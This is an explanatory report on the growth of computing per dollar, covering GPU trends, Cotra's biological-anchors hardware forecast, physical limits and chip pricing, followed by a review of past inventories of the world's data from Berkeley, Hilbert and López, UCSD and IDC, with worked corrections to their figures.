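A straight line also assumes that the percentage growth rate stays constant. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* projects from 2023 that computing will become about ten times cheaper by 2030 if the growth rate stays constant, and nearly 1,000 times cheaper if it rises. Constant growth implies a 2.5-fold gain from early 2023 to late 2025, which matches Epoch AI's sales data. These data do not rule out accelerating growth, because most of its gains would come in the final years, but the accelerating projection now requires a further 400-fold gain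 before 2030.

Finally, extending the line assumes that the causes of past gains will keep producing them at the same pace. That assumption failed for CPUs. In Coyle and Hampton's series, computing per dollar grew 57% a year from 2000 to 2005. Extending that trend would have predicted a 90-fold gain from 2005 to 2015, but the actual gain was about eightfold. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors had used proportionally less power, so designers could raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. When that stopped, CPU speeds fell behind their earlier trend, although the number of transistors kept rising.

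### Moore's law and Huang's law

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, so using it to forecast computing per dollar requires assuming that speed rises in line with transistors and that prices stay level. Doubling every two years would have increased computing per dollar 180-fold from 2006 to 2021, whereas the 2.46-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for GPUs in FP32 gives a 68-fold increase.

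Moore's law fits Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP16 series much better, since that series grew 41% a year, the rate of a two-year doubling. The match is largely a coincidence, because tensor cores and lower precision added speed that has little to do with the number of transistors, and higher chip prices offset some of that gain.

Huang's law, the 25-fold improvement every five years, describes only speed. Nvidia's 2020 A100 reaches 312 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, and its 2025 B300 reaches about 2,250 trillion, a sevenfold gain. In FP4, the B300 reaches 14,000 trillion, 45 times the A100's FP16 speed. Huang's law therefore held for those five years only if a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years from 2007 to 2025, which is an 11-fold gain every five years.

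### Cotra's forecast

The best-known forecast of computing per dollar comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She estimated when it would become affordable to train an AI system that transforms the economy. Her report is known as "biological anchors" because it bases the computing required on biological quantities, such as the computing power of the human brain. As one input to her estimate, she assumed that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after about a millionfold gain.

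*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes the reasons for her forecast of computing per dollar. From about 2008 to 2018, computing per dollar had doubled every three to four years, and she thought this slower trend was probably the better guide. But the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change of technology. An adviser had also told her that the new A100 chip improved on its predecessor, the V100, by enough to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years. The comment treats the argument from the longer trend as weak and the argument from the A100 as weaker still. It predicts that the doubling time will stay at three to four years or lengthen, and gives an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware forecast is too optimistic.

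Cotra also worked out where the gains might come from. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she found a possible 144-fold gain over about 20 years:

3 (better transistors) × 6 (chips designed for deep learning) × 2 × 2 × 2 (cheaper production and longer use) = 144

That is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than her headline rate. Better transistors provide the smallest part of it.

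Forecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk were more pessimistic about computing per dollar. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) derives a doubling time of 4.1 years from the median answers of about 30 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of them had started from an outdated Wikipedia table and predicted future prices higher than those already available.

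### Scoring the level and the growth rate

Cotra measures how many FLOP a dollar buys in a training run, so her figures depend on utilisation and on the full cost of running a chip. In 2020 she expected 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, and in 2022 she raised this to 3.8 × 10^18. Hadshar lists her three corrections: the A100 offered two to three times as much computing per dollar as the V100, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and utilisation had risen from a third to about a half. Using the midpoints of the first two ranges, the corrections multiply to 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4, which accounts for nearly all of the 9.5-fold revision.

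A comparable figure for 2025 comes from Nvidia's GB200, which has about 2.5 times the H100's FP16 speed and costs a large cloud company roughly $2.02 an hour to own and run. At 50% utilisation:

2.5 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 3,600 / 2.02 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar

Cotra used 2020 dollars, which bought about a quarter more, so the comparable figure is about 2.8 × 10^18. That is seven times her 2020 forecast and about three-quarters of her 2022 forecast. The 2020 forecast was too low mainly because of its starting data.

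Cotra's growth rate has fit the data well so far, though over a short period. With the GB300 counted at its 8-bit speed, the average AI chip sold offered 2.1 times as much computing per dollar in late 2025 as in early 2023. Her 2.5-year doubling time predicts a 2.1-fold gain, while a 4.1-year doubling time predicts a 1.6-fold gain. But those years include only one full change of chip generation. Computing per dollar rose about 2.8-fold, by Epoch AI's scores, from the A100 of 2020 to the GB200, which began selling in volume in late 2024. That is a doubling every three years, which falls between Cotra's rate and the middle of her critic's range. The superforecasters' rate looks too slow in both comparisons.

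*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, judges Cotra's forecast of FLOP per dollar to be close. Her overall timeline was off mainly because of her estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. She assumed about 30% a year, and the later estimate is 200%.

### A forecast from physical limits

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu extended the trends in the factors that make a GPU fast, stopping each one at a limit, instead of extending the trend in speed itself.

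"Predicting GPU Performance" uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to test which features best predict FP32 speed on ordinary units. Transistor size and the number of cores were enough, so the paper projects both forward. In its model, transistors shrink until they reach a limit drawn at random from a range, mostly below 3 nanometres and never below about 0.7, roughly the size of a silicon atom. After that, designers can still fit in more cores by using fewer transistors for each one, until the cores become too simple to work well. The historical minimum is about 600,000 transistors per core, and GPUs used for machine learning have at least 2.4 million.

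Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the projection 1,000 times with different limits. In the median case, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. Speed levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s.

The H100's tensor cores reach 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, but this does not contradict the model, which leaves out tensor cores. The H100's ordinary units reach 67 trillion in FP32. AMD rates its MI355X of 2025 at 157 trillion, which is above the low end of the predicted range. The MI355X reaches that speed by combining several pieces of silicon, some stacked on top of others, and the model does not account for stacking. The lowest predicted ceilings were therefore too low, but the predicted dates have not yet been tested.

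The model provides little information about computing per dollar. The researchers had wanted to forecast it but found future prices too hard to estimate, as they explain in the discussion of the LessWrong version, *Predicting GPU performance*. Their report does give a ceiling of 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use, but this appears to be a mistake. A chip running at 100 trillion FLOP/s for three years performs about 10^22 operations in total, so if it cost $10,000, it would perform about 10^18 operations per dollar.

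The choice of FP32 is a larger weakness for anyone interested in AI. In a later comment on *Trends in GPU price performance*, a researcher who worked on Epoch AI's 2022 trend study calls FP32 the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it ignores tensor cores and lower precision. The FP32 results had suggested that computing was growing more slowly than people thought, but the researcher now believes effective computing is probably growing faster than Moore's law. The researcher still thinks most progress comes from larger investment.

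Energy sets another, much more distant limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* that training runs beyond 10^35 FLOP would probably need a radically different kind of chip. This threshold is nearly a trillion times the training compute of the European Commission's 600-million-parameter example.

### Which past gains can happen again

Huang's comparison of the P100 of 2016 with the B200 of 2024 includes nearly every source of improvement. Advertised speed rose about 1,000-fold, or ten doublings in eight years. The table gives a rough breakdown of this gain, using the A100's fourfold gain from tensor cores.

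| Source of speed | Doublings | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number, from 16 to 4 | 2 | At most twice, to 2 bits and then 1 |
| Skipping zeros in sparse matrices | 1 | Only if models work with even more zeros |
| Tensor cores instead of ordinary units | 2 | No, but designers can make tensor cores larger |
| A second die | 1 | Yes, at extra cost |
| Smaller transistors, larger dies, faster clocks and other changes | 4 | Partly, and for a limited time |

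The B200 also cost about 4.5 times as much as the P100 after inflation, which cancels about two of the doublings. Subtracting another five that came from fewer bits, sparsity and the first tensor cores leaves just under three, or one every 2.9 years, which is about 27% a year. A forecaster who expects no more one-off gains should use a rate near that.

Very small transistors leak current and are harder to make reliably, and random heat can disturb them. Epoch AI cites a 2022 industry roadmap's forecast that the shrinking of chip features will level off around 2028. Rising costs may stop the shrinking before physical limits do. In the discussion under *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, a commenter who works in the industry notes that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. One that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If the doubling continued,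 by about 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world economy produces in a year. Another commenter replies that output per factory has also risen, which has kept the cost per chip fairly stable.

**Larger and multiple dies.** A die is a single piece of silicon. Its size is limited because the machines that print circuits can expose only a limited area at once. Nvidia's dies had come close to that limit by 2024, so the company built its Blackwell chips from two dies with a fast link between them. Designers can add more dies, but each one needs more silicon and power, so adding them raises a chip's speed much more than its computing per dollar. Splitting a design into smaller dies saves some money, because a defect then ruins less silicon.

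Stacking transistors in layers has a similar problem. The industry commenter explains that each layer needs its own manufacturing steps, and each step can ruin the chip. If every step had a 1% chance of ruining the chip, 90% of chips that needed 10 steps would survive, but only 37% of those that needed 100 steps would.

Developers have already had the gain from moving matrix multiplication from ordinary units to tensor cores. Later tensor cores multiply larger matrices in each cycle, which adds speed but takes up more of the chip. Further specialisation could still help. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives the example of Bitcoin mining, where single-function chips are orders of magnitude more efficient than general-purpose processors. AI models change too much for a chip that specialised, but such a chip could become worthwhile if developers settled on one model design.

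Halving the number of bits used to represent each value roughly doubles peak speed, but only two halvings are left after FP4, and a 2-bit number can take just four values. Even if models worked at 1 bit, the fourfold gain would equal only five years of progress at Cotra's rate.

The counterargument is that engineers have repeatedly found new sources of speed as old ones ran out. They added cores when clock speeds stalled, and tensor cores when ordinary cores became the constraint on AI. Cotra's 2020 breakdown allowed for one doubling from lower precision, the move from 16 bits to 8, but four years later Nvidia was selling chips with 4-bit hardware. New number formats helped make that possible. In the "microscaling" formats Nvidia now supports, each small group of numbers shares one scaling factor, so each number needs fewer bits of its own.

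A series of one-off gains can keep a trend going for decades, as long as the next one arrives in time. The record since 2006 is a good reason not to forecast a sudden stop. It is weaker evidence that growth will continue at 40% a year, because that rate depended on tensor cores and 16-bit arithmetic, and nobody has yet identified new improvements that would add as much.

### Prices, margins and competition

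Higher prices have offset much of the technical progress. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, FP32 computing per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. It would have doubled every 1.67 years if launch prices had stayed level. Some of the price increase paid for larger chips and faster memory, so chips would probably have been slower without it.

Nvidia's margin gives prices room to fall. If competition halved the price of a B200, its computing per dollar would double without any technical advance. If Nvidia sold the chip at production cost, computing per dollar would rise about 5.5-fold, equal to about six years of progress at Cotra's rate. That is an upper limit, since Nvidia also has to pay for research and software. Such a price cut can also happen only once.

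Competition has not forced such a cut so far. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance, but not by enough to cause a major shift in the market. Nvidia faces more pressure to lower its prices as more outside customers gain access to Google's and Amazon's chips. However, scarce memory puts upward pressure on prices by raising production costs for every chip designer.

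### Technical and market slowdowns

Growth in computing per dollar can slow for two reasons. In a technical slowdown, chips at a fixed precision stop getting much faster for what they cost to make. In a market slowdown, chips keep getting faster relative to their production cost, but shortages or high margins stop customers from getting the benefit. Comparing speed with production cost, as well as with purchase prices and rents, helps distinguish the two.

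CPU progress slowed for technical reasons after 2005, and cheaper manufacturing has not restored the old rate. For rented GPUs, the 2026 slowdown seems to come from the market, since the B300 offered more computing per dollar than the H100 to buyers but less to renters. The near-standstill in 2023 and early 2024 had a third cause, the gap between chip generations.

A market slowdown can reverse within a year or two, as the fall in H100 rents before 2026 showed. A technical slowdown lasts until engineers find another way to make chips faster, though it may lower prices somewhat. Cotra expected that if chips improved more slowly, designers could spread their research costs over more years of sales and owners could use each chip for longer. Each of these effects accounts for one of the three factors of two in her 144-fold estimate.

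Market slowdowns can also mislead a forecaster who fits a trend to rents or purchase prices. The trend will understate long-run growth in computing per dollar if the data end during a shortage, and overstate it if they run from a shortage to a glut.

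## Early inventories of the world's information

Researchers have to estimate how much data the world produces, because no instrument measures it. They list the media and devices that hold or carry information, from newspapers to hard disks, and multiply the number of each by how much it holds or carries. Three research groups published large inventories of this kind between 2000 and 2012. Their totals range from about 2 to more than 3,600 exabytes, mainly because the groups counted different things.

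### How a device inventory works

The communication researchers Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, give the basic formula:

capacity = sum over all technologies of (number of devices × performance per device)

Performance means bytes for a storage device, bytes per second for a connection and instructions per second for a computer. If nobody has counted the devices but spending on them is known, a researcher can multiply spending by performance per dollar, as Short, Bohn and Baru did for company servers. An inventory built this way has the same problems as measurements of computing per dollar.

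The formula gives the amount of information the equipment could handle. To estimate how much people created or received, a researcher also has to correct for idle time, copies and compression, which packs the same content into fewer bytes. Idle time alone can change a total by a factor of 200. According to Hilbert and López, the world's internet connections would have carried 13,600 exabytes in 2007 if they had all run at their advertised speed all day. People reported using the internet for 1.6 hours a day, which lowers the figure to 907 exabytes. Traffic on the main networks was only about 68 exabytes, because a connection carries almost nothing while its user reads.

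### Original information, counted once

In *How Much Info*, Lyman and Varian (2000) of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated how much storage it would take to keep everything the world produces in a year. They tried to count each new item once, however many copies existed, and converted paper and film to bytes as if they had been digitised. Their upper estimates are close to the size of the raw data. For the lower estimates, they tried to remove duplicates and assumed stronger compression.

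| Medium, 1999 | Upper estimate (terabytes) | Lower estimate (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 240 | 23 |
| Film, including X-rays | 427,216 | 58,216 |
| Optical discs | 83 | 31 |
| Camcorder tape | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Hard disks in personal computers | 766,000 | 7,660 |
| Hard disks in servers | 627,000 | 269,550 |
| Total | 2,120,539 | 635,480 |

They summarised this as 1 to 2 exabytes a year, or about 250 megabytes per person. Almost none of it was text. All the year's original printed matter made up 0.01% of the upper estimate, and the roughly 970,000 new books would have filled about one terabyte as plain text.

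The estimate for hard disks depends heavily on the correction for copies. Lyman and Varian assumed that little of what people kept on their own computers was unique, so they counted only 1% of that disk space. They counted 35% for departmental servers and 65% for the largest company servers. Overall, they treated about a fifth of all disk space as original. They assumed these shares rather than measuring them, and the shares account for most of the gap between the two totals.

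The follow-up, *How Much Information?* (2003), came from the same Berkeley department, the School of Information Management and Systems (SIMS), and covered 2002. It estimates that about 5 exabytes of new information were stored that year, 92% of it on magnetic media. The lower estimates for the separate media add up to 3.5 exabytes, and the upper estimates to 5.4.

SIMS reports growth of about 30% a year since 1999, but its upper estimates of the total rose 69% in three years, or 19% a year. Some of that rise came from adding MiniDV camcorder tape, MiniDiscs and flash memory, which the first study left out. Without them, the increase is 28%, or about 9% a year. The total for hard disks alone grew 29% a year.

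The Berkeley team also raised its upper estimate for 1999 from 2.1 to 3.2 exabytes, mainly because it now counted far more videotape. This change in what was counted raised the total by about half, almost as much as three years of growth did.

### An error in the telephone figures

SIMS also estimated that telephones, radio, television and the internet carried almost 18 exabytes of new information in 2002, about three and a half times as much as the world stored. Telephone calls accounted for 17.3 exabytes of this, but that figure appears to be about eight times too high. The world's landlines carried 3,785 billion minutes of calls, at 64,000 bits a second:

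3,785 × 10^9 × 60 × 64,000 / 8 ≈ 1.8 × 10^18 bytes, or 1.8 exabytes

The published figure of 15 exabytes is roughly what the calculation gives without dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes. The figure for mobile calls, 2.3 exabytes, has the same error and should be about 0.3 exabytes.

With both corrected, calls total 2.1 exabytes and all electronic channels about 2.7. By these figures, the world stored more new information than it sent, the reverse of the published finding. Both later inventories repeated the uncorrected comparison.

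### Capacity in optimally compressed bytes

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated how much information the world's equipment could hold, without separating originals from copies, and how much it transmitted. Their inventory covers 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007 and draws on more than 1,100 sources.

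Comparing storage over two decades requires a correction for compression. A one-megabyte disk always holds eight million bits, but how much video fits on it depends on the compression software, which can leave out whatever a computer could work out from the rest. Video compresses well because neighbouring parts of a picture are often alike, and so are successive pictures.

Hilbert and López therefore convert all content to the size it would have had with the best compression available in 2007, at a quality that people cannot tell from the original. They call the resulting units optimally compressed bytes. For hard disks, the calculation is:

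storage capacity = number of disks × bytes per disk × compression adjustment

The adjustment compares the compression in use at the time with the best available in 2007, which shrank video by a factor of 60. In their example, video was uncompressed in 1986, and typical programs shrank it by a factor of 20 in 1993 and 27 in 2000. One megabyte of disk space used for video therefore counts as 0.017 megabytes in 1986, 0.33 in 1993, 0.45 in 2000 and 1 in 2007.

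Suppose a million 10-gigabyte disks held only video in 2000. Their raw capacity would be 10 petabytes, and their adjusted capacity would be 10 × 27/60 = 4.5 petabytes. Real disks hold a mixture, so the calculation also needs estimates of the shares of text, sound, images and video.

Hilbert and López did not adjust their storage totals for how full the disks were, because they found no reliable statistics on that. An empty disk counts as much as a full one, so the totals are upper limits on the information people kept.

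The three factors multiply, which can make growth very fast. Hilbert and López imagine a device with two memory cells, one holding an uncompressed piece of an image and the other text compressed by a factor of two. That is 1 + 2 = 3 units of information. A year later there are two devices, each with three times as many cells. Eight of the 12 cells hold images compressed by a factor of 11, and four hold text compressed by a factor of five:

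8 × 11 + 4 × 5 = 108

Information capacity has grown 36-fold. Growth in the number of devices contributed a factor of two, better hardware a factor of three, and compression a factor of six. The gain from compression comes partly from the shift towards images, which compress better than text.

By this method, the world's storage capacity was 2.6 exabytes in 1986, 54 in 2000 and about 290 in 2007. Hilbert and López later revised the 2007 estimate to 309. In 2007 people received 1,900 exabytes through broadcasting, nearly all of it television, and exchanged 65 exabytes through telephones and the internet.

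### Growth in computing and storage

Hilbert and López also counted computers, so their work is a rare case of one team measuring both computing and data over the same years. The table gives their original growth rates, the rates after the 2012 revision, and the total rise each revised rate implies.

| World capacity, 1986–2007 | Growth per year, 2011 | Growth per year, revised 2012 | Rise over 21 years |
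|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 61% | 22,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 28% | 180-fold |
| Storage | 23% | 25% | 110-fold |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 7% | 4-fold |

At the revised rates, general-purpose computing doubled every 1.5 years and storage every 3.1 years. The gap in hardware growth was probably wider, because the storage figures include gains from better compression software, while the computing figures count only instructions per second and leave out gains from better algorithms. For telecommunication, Hilbert and López estimate that compression tripled the information a given connection could carry between 1986 and 2007, or about 5% growth a year.

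General-purpose computing here means personal computers, servers, phones, games consoles and similar machines. Hilbert and López put GPUs in a separate group of application-specific chips, along with the small controllers in cars and appliances. That group's capacity grew 86% a year, and GPUs had been its largest source of computing power since the mid-1990s. By 2007 general-purpose machines provided only 3% of the two groups' combined capacity, which had grown 95% a year since 2000, from 1.8 × 10^18 to 196 × 10^18 instructions per second. Storage capacity grew 28% a year over the same period.

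None of these rates measures computing per dollar, because world capacity also rises when people buy more machines. Much of the capacity was also idle. Hilbert and López estimate that people used only 6–9% of the potential of general-purpose computers, even assuming that every computer ran at full speed whenever someone was using it.

### What Americans consumed in 2008

At the University of California, San Diego, Bohn and Short (2009), in *How Much Information?*, borrowed the Berkeley title but counted something else: all the information that reached Americans outside work. If two people watch the same programme, it counts twice. For each of more than 20 sources, they multiplied the number of users by the time each spent and by the rate at which the source delivers data. Standard-definition cable television, for example, had 95.7 million viewers who watched for 4.66 hours a day, at four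 million bits (500,000 bytes) a second:

95.7 × 10^6 × 4.66 × 365 × 3,600 × 500,000 ≈ 2.93 × 10^20 bytes, or 293 exabytes

All sources totaled 3.6 zettabytes, or 34 gigabytes per person per day. Computer games made up 55% of the bytes, television 35%, cinema 10%, and everything else less than 1%.

The result for games comes largely from 21 million people with high-performance gaming computers, who account for 39% of all the bytes but less than 2% of the hours. Bohn and Short's figures imply that such a computer sent about 140 million bits a second to its screen, roughly 36 times the rate of standard television. The GPU in each player's computer generated the pictures, and the screen replaced each one a moment later, so most of these bytes never crossed a network or reached a disk.

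An article in Communications of the ACM criticised Bohn and Short's byte count for inflating the importance of video. The web provided less than 1% of the bytes, but the internet accounted for 15.6% of the hours and 24.7% of the words. Bohn and Short report all three measures for this reason. The total was 10,845 trillion words, or about 100,000 per person per day.

Consumption in bytes grew only 5.4% a year from 1980 to 2008. The population grew by about 1% a year, hours per person by 1.7% and bytes per hour by 2.8%. Bohn and Short think the capacity to process data grew much faster, by 30–60% a year. Consumption lagged because a day has only 24 hours and because the picture quality of television, the largest source in 1980, barely changed until high-definition sets arrived.

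Some of the extra capacity went to options people did not use, as the average household received about 130 television channels and watched 18. Other capacity handled what Bohn and Short call dark data, which machines create, use and discard without anyone seeing it. For example, a motion sensor for a car's airbag sends about 100 readings a second, or more than a billion over the life of the car, and only the last few before a crash matter. These readings could be counted in an inventory of all data created, but not in one of consumption.

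### Why the totals differ

The table puts the main results in exabytes.

| Inventory | Year | What it counts | Exabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyman and Varian | 1999 | New originals stored, world | 0.6–2.1 |
| SIMS | 2002 | New originals stored, world | 3.5–5.4 |
| SIMS | 2002 | New originals sent electronically, world | 17.9 (2.7 corrected) |
| Hilbert and López | 2007 | Storage capacity, world | 309 |
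| Hilbert and López | 2007 | Two-way communication, world | 65 |
| Hilbert and López | 2007 | Broadcasts received, world | 1,900 |
| Bohn and Short | 2008 | Information consumed outside work, US | 3,645 |

The different years explain little of the spread. At 25% a year, a total would grow about sevenfold in nine years, but the last total is more than 1,700 times the upper estimate in the first row.

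Whether an inventory counts copies matters far more, as American television and radio show. SIMS counted 0.006 to 0.009 exabytes of original programmes in 2002. Bohn and Short counted 1,277 exabytes in 2008, at least 140,000 times as much. They assumed similar amounts of data per hour of television, with SIMS using 1.3 to 2.25 gigabytes and Bohn and Short using 1.8 gigabytes for standard definition. But SIMS counted 3.6 million hours of original television, while Americans spent about 520 billion hours watching television. That is 144,000 hours of viewing for each original hour, which is enough to explain nearly the whole difference.

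The treatment of copies also changes which media look important. Film held 7.7% of the information in the Berkeley count but 0.64% of storage capacity in 2000, while optical discs held 0.002% of the information and 10.5% of the capacity. People used film mainly to record new material, and used CDs and DVDs mainly to distribute or back up existing material.

Hilbert and López doubt that anyone can define original information well enough to measure it, since a new song may reuse old chords and a new text always reuses old words. In principle, they write, someone could measure unique information by putting all the world's files on one giant disk and compressing them together, though no existing program could do this. Every repeated passage would take up space only once, so the size of the compressed data would be the amount of unique information.

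Estimates also depend on whether a study measures a stock, such as storage capacity, or a flow, such as yearly consumption. Bohn and Short estimated that all the world's hard disks could hold roughly 200 exabytes at the end of 2008, and that American households alone consumed about 18 times that amount in a year. Their consumption estimate was also about 13 times the 281 exabytes of digital data that the research firm IDC estimated were created worldwide in 2007.

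These differences make it unsafe to join the inventories into one curve. Joining Lyman and Varian's upper estimate for 1999 to Hilbert and López's storage capacity for 2007 would suggest growth of 86% a year. Within Hilbert and López's inventory, which uses the same definition throughout, storage grew 28% a year from 2000 to 2007.

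## IDC's estimates of data created each year

Most charts of the data the world generates use estimates from one commercial research firm, IDC, which has updated its total for almost two decades. Its estimates rise from 161 exabytes in 2006 to about 218 zettabytes in 2025, a roughly 1,350-fold increase, or 46% a year. Part of that increase probably comes from changes in what IDC counts. Storage devices keep at most a few percent of the data.

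### How the model works

IDC called its total the "digital universe" when it first published one, in a 2007 report sponsored by the storage company EMC. That report, by Gantz, Reinsel and colleagues (2007), in *The Expanding Digital Universe*, also gives the fullest public account of the method. The analysts began with 49 classes of devices and applications, from cameras and phones to medical scanners and cash machines. For each class, they estimated the installed base, meaning the number in use, and how many pictures, calls, emails or minutes of video it produced in a year. They converted these items to bytes and estimated how often people or machines copied each one. As a formula:

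data created = sum over all classes of (devices in use × items per device × bytes per item × (1 + copies per item))

For example, IDC counted 400 million digital cameras in 2006 and estimated that they took just over 150 billion pictures, or about 375 each. If each picture took up 2 megabytes, the originals came to 0.3 exabytes. Adding three copies of each would raise that to 1.2 exabytes, less than 1% of the year's total. Video and television contributed much more, because they can produce several megabytes every second. Voice calls made up close to 20% of the total, and email between people came to about 6 exabytes.

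The estimates also depend on how IDC counted copies. IDC treated a television programme as new data and its broadcast as copying, but only if someone watched. It assumed that nobody copied ordinary phone calls, because it had no public data on how many calls phone companies or governments record. It counted a picture moved from a camera to a computer as a copy, not as new data.

By 2018 IDC had renamed its total the Global DataSphere and was counting data from more than 70 categories of devices. *The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018), a white paper sponsored by the hard-drive maker Seagate, also divides the data by location. The core is company and cloud data centres. The edge is smaller equipment nearer to users, such as cell towers and servers in branch offices. Endpoints are devices at the ends of the network, such as phones, computers, cars, cameras and sensors.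 A recording can add to the total in more than one place, for example when a camera creates it and a data centre copies it.

IDC sells the details of its current model. Its nine-page 2025 taxonomy costs $7,500 and defines seven device categories: image capture, enterprise computing, personal computing, printing and scanning, embedded devices, phones and e-readers, and digital entertainment. The forecast is sold separately. Even in 2007, IDC published only combined results, partly to protect the clients who had paid for the underlying research.

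Outsiders cannot check even the largest items in IDC's estimates without the inputs. IDC predicted in a blog post that connected devices would create 79.4 zettabytes in 2025, mostly as video from devices such as surveillance cameras. A camera that records all year at four million bits a second, the rate Bohn and Short used for standard-definition television, produces about 16 terabytes. Reaching 79.4 zettabytes would take five billion such cameras, or 1.3 billion recording at 16 million bits a second. The post gives neither the number of cameras nor the recording rate.

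### Copies, video and data nobody keeps

Copies make up most of the total, and their share seems to have grown. IDC estimated in 2007 that a quarter of the digital universe was original. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (Larini, 2026), by IDC's chief executive, put the original share at one in ten. By these figures, original data grew about 540-fold, from about 40 exabytes in 2006 to 22 zettabytes in 2025. Because of increased copying, the growth factor for total data was 2.5 times as large, provided that IDC meant the same thing by "original" both times.

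Much of the rest disappears almost at once. *The Digital Universe in 2020* (Gantz and Reinsel, 2012) lists unrecorded phone calls, television pictures that people watch but do not save, surveillance images that cameras delete to make room for new ones, and data packets that routers hold briefly while passing them on.

Self-driving cars could add a lot of data of this kind. Reinsel and colleagues estimate that one car can create more than 3 terabytes an hour, mostly from its cameras. The car needs most of these images only briefly, while it steers. A million such cars driven for two hours a day would create about 2.2 zettabytes a year, or 1% of IDC's total for 2025.

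Simple sensors add little data. The 2007 report describes signals of 128 bits, and one second of standard-definition television contains as many bytes as 31,000 of them. Sensors and electronic tags therefore greatly increased the number of items in IDC's model but hardly changed the number of bytes. The 2018 white paper forecast that connected devices would create more than 90 of the 175 zettabytes in 2025, but video accounts for most of the bytes in that category too.

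IDC also counts only digital data, which inflated growth in the early years. When a household replaced an analogue television with a digital one, its viewing entered the total for the first time, even if its viewing habits stayed the same. IDC named the switch to digital television, photography and telephony as a major cause of growth between 2006 and 2010. Hilbert and López's figure for broadcasts received in 2007, which includes analogue broadcasts, is almost seven times IDC's total for all digital data that year.

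### From 33 to 175 zettabytes

The best-known forecast comes from the 2018 white paper, in which IDC predicted that the DataSphere would grow from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 in 2025. The yearly growth rate follows from the two endpoints and the seven years between them:

(175 / 33)^(1/7) − 1 = 5.30^(1/7) − 1 ≈ 0.27, or 27% a year

The white paper gives the same 27% in a chart comparing the DataSphere with individual industries' data, but press reports, including Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says*, repeated a rate of 61%. At 61% a year, 33 zettabytes would have become about 925 by 2025, more than five times the 175 forecast in the same article. The wrong figure may be the growth over two years, since 1.27 × 1.27 ≈ 1.61.

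The error changes how growth in data compares with growth in computing per dollar. At 27% a year, data doubles every 2.9 years, about as slowly as computing per dollar on the best-value GPUs in Epoch AI's 2022 study. At 61%, it would double every 1.5 years, faster than nearly every GPU trend.

### How the forecasts compare with later figures

IDC has forecast the same years more than once, so its later figures offer a rough check on its earlier ones. For 2020, Gantz and Reinsel (2010) predicted 35 zettabytes in *The Digital Universe Decade*. They raised this to 40 in 2012, and a press release in StorageNewsletter's *WW Digital Data to Grow 10x in 8 Years* (2014) gives 44. After 2020 ended, IDC put the total at 64.2, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC* (2021). For 2025, IDC forecast 163 zettabytes, according to Enterprise Storage Forum's *Worldwide Data Will Surge to 163 Zettabytes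 by 2025* (2017), and later raised this to 175.

The latest estimate for 2025 comes from Larini's presentation, which puts data generation at 6.9 petabytes a second:

6.9 × 10^15 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.18 × 10^23 bytes, or 218 zettabytes

| Report | Sponsor | Year forecast | Forecast (zettabytes) | IDC's later figure (zettabytes) | Later figure above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | EMC | 2010 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 24% |
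| 2010 | EMC | 2020 | 35 | 64.2 | 83% |
| 2012 | EMC | 2020 | 40 | 64.2 | 60% |
| 2014 | EMC | 2020 | 44 | 64.2 | 46% |
| 2017 | Seagate | 2025 | 163 | 218 | 34% |
| 2018 | Seagate | 2025 | 175 | 218 | 25% |

Every earlier forecast was lower than IDC's later figures. The 218 zettabytes for 2025 is also a forecast. Larini took it from IDC (2025), which was published in May of that year.

The 2018 forecast was too low mainly in its first two years. At the forecast growth rate of 27% a year, the total would have risen from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 53 in 2020, but IDC later put the 2020 total at 64.2, which is 21% higher. From 2020 to 2025, the total grew about 28% a year, almost exactly as forecast. The published totals do not show whether data creation really grew by 40% a year between 2018 and 2020 or whether part of the increase came from a change in IDC's model.

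Similar jumps occur between earlier reports. The 2014 forecast of a tenfold rise from 4.4 zettabytes in 2013 implies 11.8 zettabytes in 2016, but the 2017 report started from 16. The growth rate in the 2017 report implies 27 zettabytes in 2018, but the next report started from 33. Calculating growth from the starting values alone gives 50% a year from 2013 to 2018, although IDC forecast 39% a year in the 2014 report and 29% in the 2017 report.

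At least one early jump in the estimates came partly from a change in method. In *The Diverse and Exploding Digital Universe*, Gantz, Chute and colleagues (2008) raised the estimate for 2007 from 255 to 281 exabytes. They attributed the increase to faster growth in cameras and digital televisions and to a better understanding of how often people copy data.

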